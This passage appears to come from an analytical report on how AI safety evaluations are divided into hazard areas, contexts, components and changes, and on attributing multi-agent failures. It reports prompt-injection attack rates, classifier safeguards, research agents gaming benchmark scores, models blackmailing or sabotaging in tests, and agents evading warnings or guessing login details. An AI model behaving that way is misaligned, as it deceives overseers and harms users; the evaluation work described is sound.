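Anthropic made a similarly targeted change in August 2026. When it launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model, a classifier sent almost every biology question to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in that field. Anthropic calls this a "fallback". According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), the company made the classifier this broad on purpose, because its tests had indicated that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained about harmless requests setting off the safeguards, sometimes mid-task.

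Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate allowed requests from blocked ones, setting out the harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data created from the revised rules. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers more questions about symptoms and laboratory results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

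This problem was unusually easy to act on because the false alarms came from one component, which Anthropic could retrain without changing the model it protects. But the company had expected the false alarms before launch, so it can't have learned much from the complaints. The episode is better evidence of how quickly an owner can improve a component once that becomes a priority than of the effect of reporting.

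The 85% cut in fallbacks also covers only one of the two errors a classifier can make. Switching the classifier off would have cut fallbacks by 100%. Anthropic says it checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research with both good and bad uses, but it gives no rate for the harmful requests that get through. Without that rate, an outsider can't tell whether the classifier became more accurate or just more permissive.

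### Ten failures with separate tests

Many safety problems come from the model itself, and nobody can retrain only the part of a model that misbehaves. Developers can still define a kind of bad behaviour, measure it and make someone responsible for reducing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this with ten kinds of failure, but made AI agents responsible for reducing them. The failures included agreeing with a user's false belief, making claims that a source doesn't support, and following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

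Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about half an hour, received its scores and tried again. The agents could see one another's results. Every failure had between three and five benchmarks, and for each benchmark the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the training had achieved:

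closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If the model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and a perfect score is 1, the training has closed half of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with the geometric mean, multiplying the fractions together and taking the root (the cube root for three benchmarks), so an agent had to make progress on every benchmark to score above zero. An agent that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero.

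The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the model trained with the top-scoring method also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was uneven, because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

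The experiment is good evidence that someone with a clearly defined failure and quick feedback can reduce that failure. It can't show that separate results work better than an overall score, because no group of agents received only an overall score. Chen and colleagues also ran a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its safety training. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together, because fixing one can make another worse. The agent reached 65% on a combined safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers still needed the ten separate results, because they rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse.

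### When the number improves and the problem stays

A person made responsible for a number may improve it and neglect whatever it leaves out. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this is likely to happen. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which supporters expected to make teachers work harder and opponents expected to make them drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The paper also mentions a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test.

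The homework company could run into the same difficulty. Suppose it has one engineer working to reduce harmful answers about self-harm. The engineer can work on the 500 requests in the safety test or look for new ways a distressed teenager might ask for the same thing. The company can measure progress only on the first task. For simplicity, suppose also that users' protection equals the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other, so neither task helps without the other.

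On a fixed salary, the engineer is willing to work 40 hours a week and divide them as the company asks. An even split between known and new requests gives 20 × 20 = 400 units of protection. If the company then offers a bonus based on the test score, only time spent on the known requests earns extra money, so the engineer spends all the time on those. Even if the bonus persuades the engineer to work 50 hours, the protection is 50 × 0 = 0. In this case the company does best by offering no bonus, even if the test measures performance on the known requests perfectly.

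The example is extreme because an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other, so even a tiny bonus moves all the work. When the tasks compete less directly, Holmstrom and Milgrom get a less drastic answer. If the measure contains no error, their formula for the best bonus amounts to this:

bonus per measured hour = V₁ − d × V₂

V₁ and V₂ are what an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, is worth to the company, and d is how many hours of unmeasured work the engineer gives up for each extra hour of measured work. If an hour of either is worth $50 and d is 0.8, the best bonus is $50 − 0.8 × $50 = $10, a fifth of what the hour is worth. But if working on the known requests makes new ones easier to find, d is negative and the best bonus is more than $50. So the danger depends on whether the measured work takes time away from the rest or helps with it.

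At an AI company, a launch that depends on one score could pull a team's attention in the same way as a cash bonus. The agents in the experiment with ten failures were also working to raise a score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model so that random variation might raise its score. In ten, it created training data that copied the format of a benchmark. The researchers did not report any of these attempts as a method.

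In their model, the economists find it best to make one person responsible for each task. They also recommend putting the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, so that no one is tempted to neglect the tasks that are hard to measure. At the homework company, one engineer could earn a bonus for lowering the failure rate on known requests, while a colleague on a fixed salary looked for new ones.

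### Training on the test

A test score can improve more than the behaviour it is meant to measure, even when nobody cheats. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found this in *Teaching Claude Why* when they tried to correct a serious fault in Anthropic's models. Their tests place a model in a fictional situation where it can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

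The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

Training on situations like those three tests almost eliminated misbehaviour on the tests, but did not reduce it in a separate set of automated audits that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

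The researchers had more success with training conversations that looked quite different from the tests. In these, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer based on Anthropic's written principles for its models. The assistant is never tempted to do anything wrong. This data reduced misbehaviour on the three tests as much as the largest set of test-like examples had, with only a twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also had the best overall result for misbehaviour on the wider audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles, the rate of misbehaviour on the three tests was 19%.

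Other broad methods also helped. In another experiment, a large collection of documents about Anthropic's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These improvements lasted through later training.

Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations like the tests, almost never used blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. The experiments are also limited, because Anthropic was studying its own models and mostly used its small and medium-sized ones.

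Kutasov and colleagues still think it sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as a single trick that gets past a model's refusals. The result depends on whether the test covers the whole problem or only a sample of it. Correcting a bug in a function often removes the whole problem. The blackmail test, however, sampled a wider one. Anthropic's earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so it had barely covered situations in which a model acts by itself. Training on three fictional crimes filled only a small part of that gap.

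### A check that the owner never trains on

The usual answer to this objection is to keep a second test that the owner never trains on. The researchers who trained Claude needed such a test to discover that their first solution was too narrow. MLCommons keeps half of its benchmark's prompts private for the same reason. The Gender Shades auditors had not given the companies their test photographs before the repeat test, although IBM built a copy from the published description.

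A hidden test can lose its independence even if nobody trains on it. Chen and colleagues kept their hidden benchmarks out of the agents' reach and never mentioned them in the agents' instructions. But they used the results to choose which of the leading methods to study further, and a method chosen for its high score may have scored well by chance. So their final test of those methods was a separate set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

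The hidden test should also contain several kinds of questions. When the agents worked to improve a single benchmark, their results did not carry over to others. A private set of questions that closely resembles the public set might not reveal this, because a model that has learned one style of question will do well on both.

Keeping the second test secret makes it less useful for finding the fault. The product team at the homework company needs to read the failed conversations to learn what went wrong, but once it has trained on them, they are no longer an independent test. The company therefore needs one set of requests that the team can read and another that it can't. Suppose the team reduces the failure rate on the known self-harm requests from 16% to 2%, and a separate group has written 300 requests the team has never seen. If the failure rate on those has fallen from 16% to 4%, most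 of the improvement is real. If it has fallen only to 14%, most of the improvement is limited to the known requests, and the chief executive has a good reason to delay the launch. The separate group can then describe in general terms which kinds of request still cause failures. If it gives the team the 300 requests, it will have to write new ones.

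## What in an AI system could play the part of a function?

A developer who wanted to report AI safety results function by function would first have to decide what counts as a function. It could be a hazard area, a deployment context, a component, or a single change to a model's training or configuration. A good function would have an owner who can change it without disturbing the rest of the system, and a number that has a clear meaning and stays comparable from one version to the next.

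System cards already use all four, sometimes in the same table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, is especially useful because both products run on the same model, with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), its card has the same main safety sections and again covers one model with two sets of safeguards.

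OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for dangerous capabilities and for safeguards. The capabilities section is divided by hazard area into biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The safeguards section is closer to a list of components. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists headings there for safety training, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) and real-time safeguards. Google DeepMind divides its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (November 2025) by risk domain, then by capability threshold. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, followed by dangerous capabilities in three hazard areas. So hazard areas are the usual way to divide the results, and contexts and components mostly appear inside them.

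### Hazard areas

In one test, Anthropic sent its models harmful requests in 16 areas of its usage policy and in seven languages, and counted the replies that gave no help with the harm. With no system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal drugs, and less of it from requests about disordered eating and targeted violence. In the transcripts, the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case it refused to give a dose for an injection but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict, and many of these replies discouraged drug use.

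Here the split helped reviewers trace a drop of less than two percentage points to a particular habit, which is the kind of help developers want from a code scanner. But a single hazard area can need several scores. Anthropic also has another Claude model play a user who tries to steer a long conversation towards harm, using a persona, aims and tactics written by its policy experts. The table gives Fable 5.1's rate of harmless replies to single requests and the share of long conversations in which it behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic switched off the product's classifiers for all of these tests. It reviewed long conversations about disordered eating but did not score them.

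| Hazard area | Single requests, no system prompt | Single requests, claude.ai prompt | Long conversations, no system prompt | Long conversations, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.90% | 99.98% | 84% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 100% | 60% | 94% |
| Election integrity | 99.67% | 100% | 90% | 88% |
| Disordered eating | 95.69% | 99.43% | not scored | not scored |

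In long conversations about self-harm without a system prompt, the model went wrong four times in ten, though its results on single requests alone would suggest the problem was solved. The long-conversation figures can't be used to rank the hazards, because Anthropic marks each area by its own rules and warns against comparing scores across areas.

The owner is also not entirely clear. Anthropic's policy experts write the self-harm test and read the failures, so they own the test, but they can't change the model's behaviour on self-harm alone, because no known part of the model handles only that subject. Before launch, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, steering the model away from describing self-harm as effective. The company says this partly fixed the problem. Retraining might fix more of it but, as Chen and colleagues noted, could make another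 area worse.

A hazard area can keep its name for years while the test behind it changes. Anthropic has replaced its test for influence operations, which are campaigns that use fake accounts or hidden sponsors to sway the public. The new test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each and counts partial help as harmful. A lower score than in an earlier card could result from stricter marking alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores in older cards are generally not directly comparable with its own, for similar reasons. Both companies therefore publish new results for older models alongside those for the new model. Readers can compare versions within a card, but they can't follow a hazard area through a series of cards as researchers followed one Java method through 73 revisions.

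Even within a card, small differences between scores may be due to chance. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the previous pair, also share a model. Without a system prompt, they scored 58% and 54% on long conversations about self-harm, each with a margin of error of 14 points.

### Deployment contexts

The same table shows how much the results depend on context. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1's score on long conversations about self-harm rose from 60% to 94%. On election integrity, the prompt made no clear difference, since the fall from 90% to 88% is within the margin of error. Across all 16 policy areas, the prompt raised the rate of harmless replies to single requests from 94.67% to 99.53%. Refusals of legitimate requests rose only slightly, from none to 0.34%.

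The context can reverse a comparison between models. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 without a system prompt, but better on claude.ai, with 99.53% against 98.54%. A buyer asking which model is safer needs to say where it will run.

A result for a deployment context describes the model in one product, so that product's team is the natural owner of the result. The team can rewrite its system prompt without affecting any other product. The results without a system prompt have no such owner at Anthropic, because they represent products that other companies build on the model. The 60% figure gives the homework company a reason to write careful instructions about self-harm, and Anthropic encourages such developers to add their own safeguards. The company would still have to test its own product, because neither column of the table matches it.

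Anthropic also divides some results by what an agent is doing, including those for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction, such as to forward private messages, in an email or something else the agent will read. Before Anthropic switched on its specific protections, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 9.26% of attempts when the agent was coding, 2.64% when it was browsing the web and 0.07% when it was operating a computer through the screen.

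The attackers were not equally strong, so coding may not be the most dangerous setting, despite these figures. For coding and computer use, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, supplied an automated attacker that it had trained on the test scenarios and that had 200 attempts at each one. The browser attacks came from earlier tests against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and had ten attempts per scenario. When Gray Swan built a stronger attacker for coding, its success rate against Fable 5.1 was 56.87%. Anthropic will use that attacker as its main coding test, so its next coding figure won't be comparable with 9.26%.

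There are also far more contexts than anyone can test. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several working together, but xAI tested it as a single agent unless its card states otherwise. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says this result mostly applies to use inside the company, because outside users do different things.

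Sometimes the context alone causes problems. In a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams of experts reported significant problems. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic attributed them to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model.

### Components

Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights, any real difference between them should come from what surrounds the model. But the names can mean different things in different sections of the card. In the tests of harmful requests, Anthropic switched off the production safeguards for both. Where the card distinguishes the two in those tests, "Mythos 5.1" means the model with no system prompt and "Fable 5.1" means the model with the claude.ai prompt. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the prompt, not the classifiers.

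The effect of the classifiers is clearer in cybersecurity. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off fully succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts to write code that exploited known flaws in Firefox. In Fable 5.1, a small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity and flags anything related to cyberattacks. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the request. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. These safeguards fired so consistently in the cyber tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic saw no need to report separate scores for Fable 5.1.

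A component is the closest thing in an AI system to a function. A team maintains each component and, unless it is the model itself, can usually replace it without retraining anything else. Anthropic did this when it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier. The team can also test each new version of a classifier on the same set of requests.

A component's results depend on the components around it. In the coding test with the weaker attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, because the cyber classifier had intervened. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall success rate of 9.26% therefore almost entirely reflects the older model, Opus 4.8 (0.95 × 9.77% ≈ 9.3%). Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

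The 369 requests may have been easier to resist, since they were the ones that the classifier let through. But the stronger attacker produced the same pattern, with no successes in 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The fallback was a weakness in the browser test, where older models took over in 16% of attempts and accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. But it made no difference on another set of attacks from Gray Swan, which succeeded on 0.06% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 answered.

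Anthropic also has probes that look for injected instructions, and their effect varied just as much. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the attack success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% for Opus 5, an 80% reduction, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% for Claude Sonnet 5, a 19% reduction. (Both models used extended thinking, which means they reasoned at length before acting.) The probes may differ between models, but it is also likely that Sonnet 5 already resisted most of the attacks that probes catch. Either way, the statement "the probes stop 80% of attacks" would mislead someone using Sonnet 5, even though it holds for Opus 5.

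Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were both tested on Gray Swan's benchmark of about 1,800 attacks. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for Astra. Anthropic's figure covers the model, its blocking classifiers and the fallback, but not its protections against prompt injection. OpenAI's covers a version of Astra with safeguards on. The two figures cover different sets of components, though Fable 5.1 may well be more robust.

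### Before and after the safeguards

One proposal would make this clearer by requiring at least two measurements of every model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues that developers should test each model with and without its safety measures. A pre-mitigation model, as the paper uses the term, refuses nothing, so its results show what it could do for someone who got past every safeguard. A post-mitigation model has been trained to refuse harmful requests, has filters around it, or both. Its results show how well those measures work.

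Neither result alone shows much about how dangerous a model is. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be a serious risk if someone steals its weights, and one that answers such requests may be harmless if its answers are useless. The table gives the advice Bowen and colleagues derive from the two results together. "Open weights" means that anyone can download the model.

| | With safeguards, the model refuses reliably | With safeguards, the model often complies |
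|---|---|---|
| **Without safeguards, no dangerous capability** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but needs better safeguards before a more capable model follows |
| **Without safeguards, a dangerous capability** | May be safe as an online service if the company protects the weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Bowen and colleagues tried this on four then-current models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of their work. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability from multiple-choice chemistry questions too mild to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with 50% of these, and the other three with fewer than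 15%. With cutoffs of 60% for capability and 20% for compliance, only GPT-4o combined high capability with weak refusals. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoffs were arbitrary, so this result illustrates the method and is not a verdict on the models.

A survey of developers found that few reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1, in some detail. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for dangerous capabilities, but didn't define the term or give results for the models with safeguards. Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with safeguards. Meta published one sentence about Llama 3.1 and weapons, and didn't make clear which version it had tested. Alibaba published a brief evaluation of Qwen with safeguards, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards, possibly because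 companies didn't give them access to any other version.

The survey dates from early 2025, and the largest developers now report more. Anthropic tested agents on influence operations using a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacked much of the training to refuse harmful requests. This version scored 29.5 out of 32 at running a campaign to discourage voting, while the finished model refused to take part. In Bowen and colleagues' terms, this is a dangerous capability with reliable refusals, although Anthropic calls the capability result inconclusive because the targets were simulated.

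SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a comparison. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested the same model with full safeguards, with the biology classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards at all. One benchmark contained requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. With full safeguards, every version refused them. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, so the classifiers had masked a weakness in the model. SecureBio sent its first findings to OpenAI, which provided updated versions before releasing the model. With the classifiers still off, the updated version refused every request in that test.

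A test of the whole product would have found nothing wrong. The split result identified a component, reached its owner in time, and led to a change. But it covers only one benchmark, and a fix that works on one benchmark may be as narrow as the first attempt to train blackmail out of Claude.

SecureBio's three settings are also more informative than two, because a before-and-after comparison treats refusal training and classifiers as one safeguard, although different people may be responsible for them. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so a version from before the safeguards may never have existed. The developer then has to build one for the test, and the results apply to a model that nobody uses.

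Nor do these results divide the credit neatly. Suppose the homework company sends its 10,000 harmful requests to four versions of its product:

| Safeguards switched on | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| Classifier only | 2,000 |
| Refusal training only | 900 |
| Both | 100 |

The classifier prevents 8,000 harmful answers if it is the only safeguard, but only 800 if the model's refusals are already in place. Both figures are correct. The larger one matters to someone who worries that a jailbreak will defeat the refusals, and the smaller one to someone deciding whether the classifier is worth its cost. A report that credits the classifier with a single figure has to choose between them, so it is better to publish all four results, with neither safeguard, each one alone, and both together.

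### Single changes

A result can describe the effect of a change instead of describing a part. This was the approach that worked at Facebook, where Infer commented on each new code change. The reported number is the difference between test results before and after the change, and whoever made the change is responsible for it.

OpenAI reports a change of this kind for agents that work with email, sales software and other office tools. The tasks contained traps such as ambiguous instructions, but each had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions about when the agent must stop and ask the user for approval. Users get the policy by default. The table gives the percentage of unwanted outcomes overall and for four of the seven types OpenAI measured.

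| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Leaks of data | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy removed more than half of the unwanted outcomes, and it worked best on unauthorised transactions. For Astra, it reduced unwanted outcomes by only 0.4 percentage points overall, perhaps because Astra already behaved more cautiously. Astra's rate of data leaks was slightly higher with the policy, but this may be chance. The measured effect of a change therefore applies only to the version tested, and a team that keeps the policy for the next model has to measure its effect again.

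Configuration changes could play the part of a function because a developer can switch them on and off. But few changes have their own separate result. Anthropic measured the whole claude.ai prompt but gave no figure for the line it added about self-harm, so the person who wrote that line can't tell how much it helped.

Changes to training are harder to isolate. OpenAI says its improvements to Astra's alignment ranged from how it chose training data to how it graded the model's behaviour. When Astra met a warning or barrier in a work task, it tried to get around it 19% of the time, compared with 64% for Sol. This is a clear improvement, but nobody can tell from these rates which change to keep. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) comes closer to reporting on a change, because it is a separate card for an October update to two existing models. But an update can contain many changes,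 and some may cancel out in an overall result.

A change to training can also affect a model's behavior on tasks that the change didn't involve. Some of the exercises in which Mythos 5.1 learned to use a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details, and the habit spread to other computer exercises. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from later training runs, but that couldn't undo the habit in a model that had already learned it. To measure the faulty exercises' effect exactly, Anthropic would have to train the model again without them and change nothing else, which is expensive for a large model.

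### How the candidates compare

| Unit | What one number describes | Possible owner | Can the owner change it alone? | Is it comparable between versions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard area | How often the system fails on one kind of harmful request or task | A policy expert or safety team, who often own only the test | Rarely, because retraining affects other areas | Only if the developer runs the same test on both versions |
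| Deployment context | How the model behaves in one product or kind of work | The product team, or a customer who builds on the model | Mostly, through prompts, tools and permissions | Only while the product and the attacks stay the same |
| Component | What one part catches, misses or does, given the parts around it | The team that maintains it | Usually for a classifier or prompt, but not for part of a model | Yes on a fixed test, although its effect on the whole system may change |
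| Single change | The difference between results before and after | Whoever made the change | Yes for a setting, but a training change may require retraining | No, since the effect has to be measured again on each model |

No row has a good answer in every column. Components come closest, at least while they are small and separate from the model. Developers use hazard areas most, but these are hard to change separately.

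### A function has an address

When a scanner flags a function, it gives a file and line number, so the developer can find the code that produced the warning. A hazard area has no such location. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1*, for example, bases its capability thresholds on an analysis of "the main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm. This is a sensible way to decide what to test, but it starts from harms, so the resulting areas need not match how engineers built the system.

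Evaluators can change what a hazard area covers without changing the system. When Anthropic replaced its test for influence operations, the score for that area could change even though the model was the same. A programmer, by contrast, has to edit the program to merge two functions or split one.

One fault can also show up in several hazard areas. Anthropic's reviewers found that, across long conversations on different subjects, Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what a user wanted, and sometimes gave way on a point it had earlier refused. Someone who reads a separate score for each hazard area might assign the same weakness to several teams, each of which would see only part of it. Conversely, a single low score for self-harm might result from poor advice, a missing line in a system prompt and a tendency to give way in long conversations, which each need a different repair.

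Testers can point to a specific classifier, system prompt or tool. They can also point to the model, but it is a single file or set of files that determines most of the behaviour under test. In this respect an AI system resembles the old COBOL programs, which nobody could test in smaller pieces.

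## Can an AI failure be traced to the part that caused it?

Some AI failures are easy to trace. For instance, the homework company can check its logs to see whether its classifier let a harmful request through. Tracing is harder when several AI agents share a task, because one agent's mistake may only show up in another agent's work. Even the best tracing methods often pick the wrong agent. When the fault lies inside a single model, developers can sometimes find the training that caused it, but they rarely find a separate part to repair.

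### The responsible agent and the decisive step

In a multi-agent system, one language model might plan the work, another search the web, a third write the answer and a fourth check it. A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails. But an agent can fail silently, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), and a bad early decision may have no visible effect until many steps later.

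*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a measurable task called failure attribution. Given the log of a failed run, a method has to identify the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue would have made the run succeed. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. The paper's benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs in which experts have marked the agent and the step.

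Suppose the homework company rebuilds its product as a planner, a searcher, a writer and a checker, each with its own team. A pupil asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take. The searcher copies the adult dose, the writer repeats it and the checker approves the answer. The pupil sees the writer's text, but the searcher made the decisive error, because the answer would have been safe if the searcher had copied the right dose.

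A different definition would assign the failure to a different team. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. They treat a mistake as recoverable while a later agent still has the job of catching it, so they would hold the checker responsible for the wrong dose. Both definitions are reasonable, but a company has to choose one before it can use the results to assign work.

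Experts also disagree about individual cases. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had experts label 220 failed runs independently, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

### How often the methods are right

Who&When is split into longer logs, which average 29 steps, and shorter logs, which average 9. In one of the original methods, a language model reads the whole log at once and names the agent and step that caused the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more elaborate method, EMFA, which uses GPT-4o to reconstruct how errors spread from step to step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic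 Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models, including Claude Opus 5, by asking them directly. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how each agent used the information it received. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
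| Whole log at once (2025) | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| EMFA with GPT-4o (2026) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly (2026) | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |
| BLADE (2026) | 58.6 | 31.0 | 66.7 | 54.0 |

In 2025, random guessing found the step that caused the failure in short logs slightly more often than any of the three original methods. The 2026 methods find it in about half of the short logs and a third of the long ones, and their results are too close to rank them. Opus 5's percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs, in which case it would have found the right step in ten.

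Part of the remaining difficulty may be that a model's answers don't reflect all the information in its internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small open model, as it processed the short logs. The classifier found the decisive step 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time.

### Checking each handoff

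BLADE's central idea is that knowing where information came from does not show where it went wrong. In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error passes into the final answer. A method that only traced the answer to its source would arrive at the program, which had made no mistake.

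BLADE has three stages, all using a model called Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. For each step in the log, Jev first estimates which earlier step it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. BLADE then picks at most two likely sources for each step, and Jev assesses whether the agent used each source faithfully, introduced a new error, passed on an old one or corrected it. Finally, Jev processes the whole log again with these findings attached and picks the decisive step. It can still choose a step where it found no error, since some errors do no damage and others get corrected later.

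Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs in five groups. With each group weighted equally, BLADE identified the right agent 66.8% of the time and the right step 57.6%. Without the checks' findings, Jev identified the right step 52.0% of the time, so the checks helped modestly.

The averages probably overstate how well the method works. In three of the five groups, researchers had planted an error in each run, and BLADE found the right step in 56.6% to 80.9% of those runs. A natural failure can contain several mistakes, most of which may not matter. In one group with planted errors, 59.5% of the decisions that BLADE flagged as introducing an error were decisive, compared with 11.9% in the natural failures of Who&When.

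A dedicated model trained on labelled failures can do better. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.0% for agents and 63.3% for steps, but on a different test set. All these benchmarks contain mostly wrong answers to questions and failed coding tasks, so the rates for safety failures could be higher or lower.

### What the log leaves out

The Who&When logs record what each agent produced but not everything it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from the log. For example, if the searcher reports the adult dose, the searcher might have made the error, or the planner might not have passed on that the user was a child.

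They therefore recorded the full input to every step, along with each agent's instructions, its tools and the design of the system. With outputs alone, their main method found the right agent 54% of the time and the right step 17% of the time. The full record raised these figures to 66% and 30%. This is a large improvement, and a company only has to keep better logs to get it.

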